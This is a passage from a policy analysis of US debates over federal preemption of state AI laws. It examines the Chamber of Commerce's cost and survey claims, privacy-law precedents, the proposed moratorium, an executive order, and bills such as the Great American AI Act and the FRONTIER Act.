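Crenshaw could answer that companies find it easier to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, and some software vendors probably do. But an Ohio landlord with only Ohio tenants has no reason to follow Colorado's law, and a national employer could offer human review only to applicants in Colorado. Some of the predicted losses in Colorado also come from businesses moving to states with looser rules. If every state had the same law, businesses would have no looser state to move to, so a national estimate has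 to exclude those losses. Crenshaw and Richards did not say whether theirs did.

Evidence from privacy law has a similar problem. Truth on the Market cites a study that found 33 percent fewer new apps than expected in Europe after the GDPR, and an estimate that California's privacy law cost businesses $55 billion. Both are reasons to worry about strict rules, but the GDPR is a single regulation that replaced differing national laws across the EU, so if anything it shows that a uniform law can be burdensome too.

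The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion. Elsewhere CCIA estimates up to $269 billion over a decade, with $65 billion from cheaper procurement and as much as $204 billion from extra tax revenue. The second estimate depends on the claim that without preemption, AI adoption "would likely slow massively." Yet in the Chamber's own surveys, the share of small businesses using generative AI rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2025 while states were already passing AI laws, though it might have risen faster without them.

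A uniform law can also remove protections people already have. In an April 2026 letter opposing a federal privacy bill, California's privacy regulator urged Congress to set "a floor, not a ceiling," according to TechInformed (2026). The savings from a single standard depend partly on how many of those protections it keeps.

### California's rules on automated decisions

Crenshaw and Richards' other main example was a set of rules from that regulator, CalPrivacy. The rules cover automated decisions in fields such as lending, health care, employment and education, and in many cases let people opt out of such decisions. Crenshaw and Richards complained that the agency had expanded one line of a privacy statute into ten pages, at a projected cost to businesses of more than half a billion dollars. They wrote that the rules, together with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, would cost each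 small business in California nearly $16,000 a year, and that the 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would face significant costs to operate in all markets.

Few of those businesses would pay this. California's privacy law applies only to companies that do business in the state and meet at least one of three tests: they have annual revenue above roughly $26 million; they buy, sell or share personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households; or they get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. A neighborhood café would normally meet none of these tests. The $16,000 may be a fair estimate for a small company that the law covers, such as a data broker, but it is of little use in estimating costs for the typical small business.

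### What small businesses told the Chamber

Crenshaw's evidence from businesses is an annual survey that C_TEC commissions from the firm Teneo Research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025) reports the answers of 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 employees, which Teneo surveyed online in June 2025. When the results came out, Crenshaw said that concern about a patchwork was the highest the survey had found (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

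Crenshaw and Richards wrote that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about costs from conflicting AI laws. The survey asked whether owners agreed that they were worried complying with "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" would expose them to higher compliance and litigation costs. The question did not separate AI from privacy, and people tend to agree with interviewers' statements. Still, agreement rose by 14 percentage points in a year, which suggests that the worry is growing.

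They also wrote that a third of owners would scale down their use of AI under rules like those in Colorado and California, and that "another fifth" would be less likely to use it at all. The survey described rules requiring disclosure, risk assessments, explanations and human oversight, and asked owners what effects they would have. The answer that 33 percent chose was that AI would get more expensive. 29 percent said they would use fewer types of AI platforms, 28 percent would use AI for fewer tasks, and 21 percent would be less likely to use it. Owners could choose several answers, so the 21 percent are not necessarily additional owners. The share who expect to cut back could be higher than a third. But the question was about one set of rules, so it also measures the effect of strictness, not the cost of differences between states.

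The most widely repeated finding is that 82 percent of small businesses using AI added staff in the past year. Representative Roger Williams, who chairs the House Small Business Committee, cited it at a hearing on July 14, 2026, according to Legis1. The finding does not show that AI caused the hiring, because growing companies may be more likely to buy new software. The businesses in the sample also seem unusually keen on technology, since 37 percent of them used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform.

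According to ASBN's *Congress examines AI's impact on small business growth*, Crenshaw testified at the same hearing that 58 percent of small businesses use generative AI and that about a third of those that don't cite regulatory uncertainty. Another third were unsure how AI applied to their business, and about a fifth could not find trained workers. In the 2025 survey, 28 percent of non-users had cited legal or compliance concerns, behind the quality of the tools (33 percent) and their cost (30 percent). A separate survey by Reimagine Main Street (2025) found that owners still exploring AI needed easy tools, training and affordable prices. Regulation is one barrier among several, and a federal law preempting state laws would not address the others.

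Federal statistics give a much lower rate of AI use. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) cites a Census Bureau survey that found a rate of 8.8 percent among businesses of the same size, fewer than 250 employees. Differences in the survey questions probably explain most of the gap. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The Chamber asked which technologies owners used at work, so someone who occasionally drafted an email with ChatGPT would count. After the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover any business function, it found a rate of 17.3 percent among all US businesses in late 2025, according to *Census Data Shows Smallest Firms Leading Small-Business AI Adoption* (Johnson, 2026). The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*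 (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of 13,608 small firms were using AI or planning to in 2024.

The Chamber's 58 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many businesses state AI laws would burden, because even Colorado's original law did not regulate uses like drafting emails and product descriptions. The figure may well be a fair count of owners who have tried a chatbot.

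## Should Congress override state AI laws?

Crenshaw wants Congress to override state laws that regulate AI across many industries, but to let states keep enforcing their general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. In their November 2025 article, Crenshaw and Richards asked Congress to prevent "sweeping AI proposals like those in Colorado, California, and New York." They also supported narrow new statutes such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against sharing intimate images, including AI fakes, without the consent of the people shown.

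Under this division, a state could still sue an employer whose hiring software discriminated, but it could not require the employer to assess the software every year or to tell applicants that a program had scored them.

But the general laws might change. Crenshaw wants a federal privacy law to displace the state ones. A month before the article, Richards (2025) wrote in the Chamber's comments to the White House science office that discrimination claims over AI models should require proof of intent, not just disparate impact. Crenshaw did not sign those comments. Few vendors intend to discriminate, so disparate impact is probably the part of civil rights law that matters most for hiring software. Without it, the argument that existing law already covers AI is much weaker. Richards also wanted insurance regulation to stay with the states.

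The Chamber opposes broad city rules too. In October 2026, Tomkowitz objected on its behalf to a package of New York City bills, partly because their definitions could cover ordinary customer service software (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, 2026). He also suggested that the city might not need the bills, since the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. A year earlier, Crenshaw and Richards had complained about a New York bill, apparently the RAISE Act, that was then on its way to the governor.

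### Privacy as the model

Crenshaw developed his views on preemption in the debate over privacy law. Crenshaw (2022) supported Virginia's privacy law, though he called it imperfect. He said a national law should let people see, correct and delete their data, refuse targeted advertising, and decide whether companies may collect sensitive information. He opposed a private right of action because he expected it to lead to abusive class actions.

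Congress came fairly close to a national privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). Crenshaw opposed the bill as drafted. It would have displaced state laws only on matters it covered, let California keep parts of its own law, and allowed some private lawsuits. He said it would create "a new national privacy patchwork." In a draft letter, the Chamber had counted fifteen state laws that the bill would leave in place, according to Reason's *Trade Associations, Chamber of Commerce Warn of Danger in Data Privacy Bill*. The Chamber later opposed another bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, on similar grounds.

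The Chamber worked against two national privacy bills partly because they would have left too much state law in force. Both bills had other opponents, and neither passed.

The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, is much closer to what Crenshaw wants. It would cover companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026). It would also cover companies that handle the data of 100,000 consumers and get a quarter of their revenue from selling it. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it.

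Much of Crenshaw's case for the bill concerns the wording of its preemption clause. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, contrasted laws that preempt whatever they "cover" with laws that preempt whatever is "related to" their subject. The Supreme Court reads "covering" narrowly, so a state law is preempted only if the federal rules largely deal with the same matter. If a federal privacy law didn't address face recognition, a state's face recognition law would probably survive under the "covered by" wording but might not under "related to." Crenshaw prefers "related to" because Congress would otherwise have to match every state requirement, including ones that states have not yet thought of. Opponents could object to that same breadth, since it could remove a state protection without replacing it.

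Crenshaw answered the charge of a "race to the bottom" in a 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed, *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act*. Twenty states have passed privacy laws similar to Virginia's, and he argued that the bill would extend their approach to 150 million people who lack such rights. It would also let people in Utah and Iowa opt out of targeted advertising, a right he said their own laws did not explicitly provide. But Marylanders would lose their state's rule that companies may collect only the data they need for a product the customer has asked for. Crenshaw considers that limit a mistake and says it would prevent companies from collecting data they need to detect fraud.

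The bill would also let people opt out of automated profiling in important decisions about jobs, credit and housing. Crenshaw praised this right in June 2026, seven months after he and Richards had complained that California's opt-outs were "functionally breaking" online services. California's rules may be stricter in their details, but he seems willing to accept a fairly demanding rule on automated decisions if it is the only such rule and individuals can't sue under it.

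Crenshaw applied the same conditions to children's online safety. In *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter he signed that August, he asked senators for a single national standard enforced by public agencies. The SECURE Data Act was then still in a House committee, and LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists only Republican sponsors.

### The ten-year moratorium

The Chamber had no AI equivalent of the Virginia law to offer, and it supported blocking state AI laws before Congress had written a replacement. On May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, held a hearing on winning the "AI race." In a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), Crenshaw said, "Senator Cruz is right." He compared AI to the early internet and asked for a national policy instead of a patchwork, but did not mention a moratorium.

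House Republicans soon put a ban in that year's budget bill. It would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the text quoted by NAIA, a group that supported the plan. Exceptions included rules imposed under federal law. The ban would have covered far more than rules on frontier models, including rules on software that ranks job applicants.

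Richards, not Crenshaw, made the Chamber's detailed case for the moratorium. Richards (2025) wrote in June that it would give Congress "breathing room" to write a federal framework, and that state attorneys general could meanwhile still use consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against companies that misused AI. He pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that Congress could pass important legislation. The Chamber also signed a coalition letter supporting the moratorium, along with the Meat Institute, a wholesalers' association and several local chambers in Alabama (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

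The TAKE IT DOWN Act is weak evidence that Congress would use the moratorium well, because the act deals with one widely hated abuse. On privacy, Crenshaw himself says that businesses have waited more than a decade for Congress to act. The moratorium would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress replaced the state laws, and ChatGPT was less than three years old when Congress considered it.

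The Senate Commerce Committee tried a milder version, which would have withheld certain federal funds from states that regulated AI. *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) lists supporters and opponents from both parties. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI Act, joined Cruz and the Chamber in support. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas opposed the plan, as did Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

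### Trump's order and framework

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from the share of a federal broadband program's money not needed for building networks.

The order did not repeal any state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade judges, one case at a time, that a state law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law. The DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* doubted that the government had much legal authority for some of the order's provisions, including the one on broadband money. The order also gave agencies several preemption tasks to finish by March 11, 2026, but only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to the Washington Legal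 Foundation (2026).

These limits help explain why Crenshaw's statement for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also called on Congress to act. A later president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI, and a company planning several years ahead can't rely on lawsuits that the government has not yet won.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework requested legislation but did not change any law, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explained. Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, applauded Trump for "providing a vision for a single national AI framework," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Four days earlier, Crenshaw (2026) had called for federal frameworks on privacy and AI in a post about a Chamber technology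 summit, but did not say what the AI framework should require.

Preemption could also come with terms the Chamber dislikes. One bill that spring would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models but let private parties sue developers over defective AI systems, according to the National Law Review.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the first bipartisan draft to combine preemption with substantial federal duties. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. "Development" meant what a developer does before releasing a model, so states could still have regulated what happened afterwards. Their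 general laws would also have stayed in force.

In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and undergo an audit twice a year by a federally licensed organization. Developers would also have had to report serious safety incidents to a federal AI center. These requirements, too, would have expired after three years. The draft defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue and set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

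Lawyers and reporters disagreed about which state laws the draft would have displaced. DLA Piper thought it could displace the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave the Illinois law in place but displace a California law on disclosing training data. DLA Piper's reading seems to fit the text better, because much of what the frontier laws require happens before a developer releases a model.

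Under either reading, the draft would have done little for the small businesses in Crenshaw's argument. A company that uses AI to choose among job applicants or tenants is a deployer, and states could have kept regulating deployers. Colorado's notices to applicants and California's opt-outs would probably have survived. The draft would mainly have helped companies that build models.

This may help explain the Chamber's caution. Testifying for the Chamber on June 30, Marty Durbin (2026) asked Congress for a national AI framework that would use existing laws first and add safeguards for high-impact uses. He gave principles for the framework but did not say how much state law it should displace. He was much more definite about privacy and urged the committee to advance the SECURE Data Act quickly. It is unclear whether Crenshaw supported the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

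### The case for leaving states alone

Opponents feared that the draft would stop states from acting but not give people equivalent federal protection. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), J.B. Branch pointed out that the draft did not address fraud, AI companions, or discrimination in hiring and housing, and that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass protections of its own. Branch overstated the loss, since states could still have regulated many of these uses.

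The draft did leave a gap for rules on building AI, however. It would have blocked state laws on the development of any model, but its main safety duties applied only to frontier developers. For example, a state could not have required a small vendor of hiring software to test its model for bias before selling it, and the federal audits would not have covered that vendor either. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states made a similar point in a letter described in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They also predicted that technology companies would cite the broad wording in court to challenge laws Congress had not meant to displace.

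Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and supported its audits. But he said "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," according to ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet, but considered it harmful overall because of its preemption. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

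Others objected for different reasons. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter." NetChoice, a technology trade group, worried that the audits would expose trade secrets.

Opponents also argue that states can act faster than Congress and correct their mistakes sooner. Representative Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, cited Utah, which passed a law on disclosing the use of generative AI in 2024 and updated it the next year to cover mental health chatbots. Colorado also rewrote its AI Act. That example reflects less well on the states, but it showed the rest of the country that the first version was hard to carry out.

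Crenshaw may have provided the best example himself in the Washington Examiner, where he wrote that most states had taken a "constructive approach" to privacy and praised the SECURE Data Act because "it learns from the states." If Congress had imposed a ten-year moratorium on state privacy laws in 2018, Virginia could not have enforced the law he now wants to build on, and nineteen other states could not have tried versions of it.

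In defense of preemption, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI risks "don't stop at state lines" and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Kevin Frazier, in testimony to a House committee, argued that threats to national security and the economy make frontier models a federal matter. This argument is persuasive for frontier models, which a few companies build for the whole country, but less so for a landlord's screening software. It also supports passing a federal law more than suspending state laws before there is one.

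Another reply is that preemption can be temporary. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) called for a limited period of preemption while Congress worked on a lasting framework. The signers also feared that a few states would otherwise set the rules for everyone. They have a point, because people in Ohio can't vote in California. But a temporary ban on state laws works only if Congress then acts, and companies content with the ban would have little reason to press for new duties. The Obernolte-Trahan draft handled this better than the 2025 moratorium did, because its main federal duties would have expired at about the same time as its ban on state laws.

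### A floor in place of a ceiling

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It covered only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting.

Political support for even this much preemption then weakened. Bullock traced a wider change in attitudes to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump officials took the security risks of AI more seriously after that. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push a bill through after the midterm elections, before the new Congress took office (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Democrats then won the House. On November 19, Trahan released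 an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version by early December.

Two other proposals appeared early that month. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors include Don Beyer, who had raised doubts about voluntary standards at Crenshaw's 2022 hearing. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) for the newsletter Transformer, noted that neither these two bills nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

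None of the three is law. If one passed, companies would have to follow it as well as any stricter state laws. That could still reduce the patchwork a little if some states were satisfied with the federal rules and stopped writing their own. But it is close to the arrangement Crenshaw rejected for privacy in 2022, when he wrote that Congress should refuse any further exceptions for state laws.
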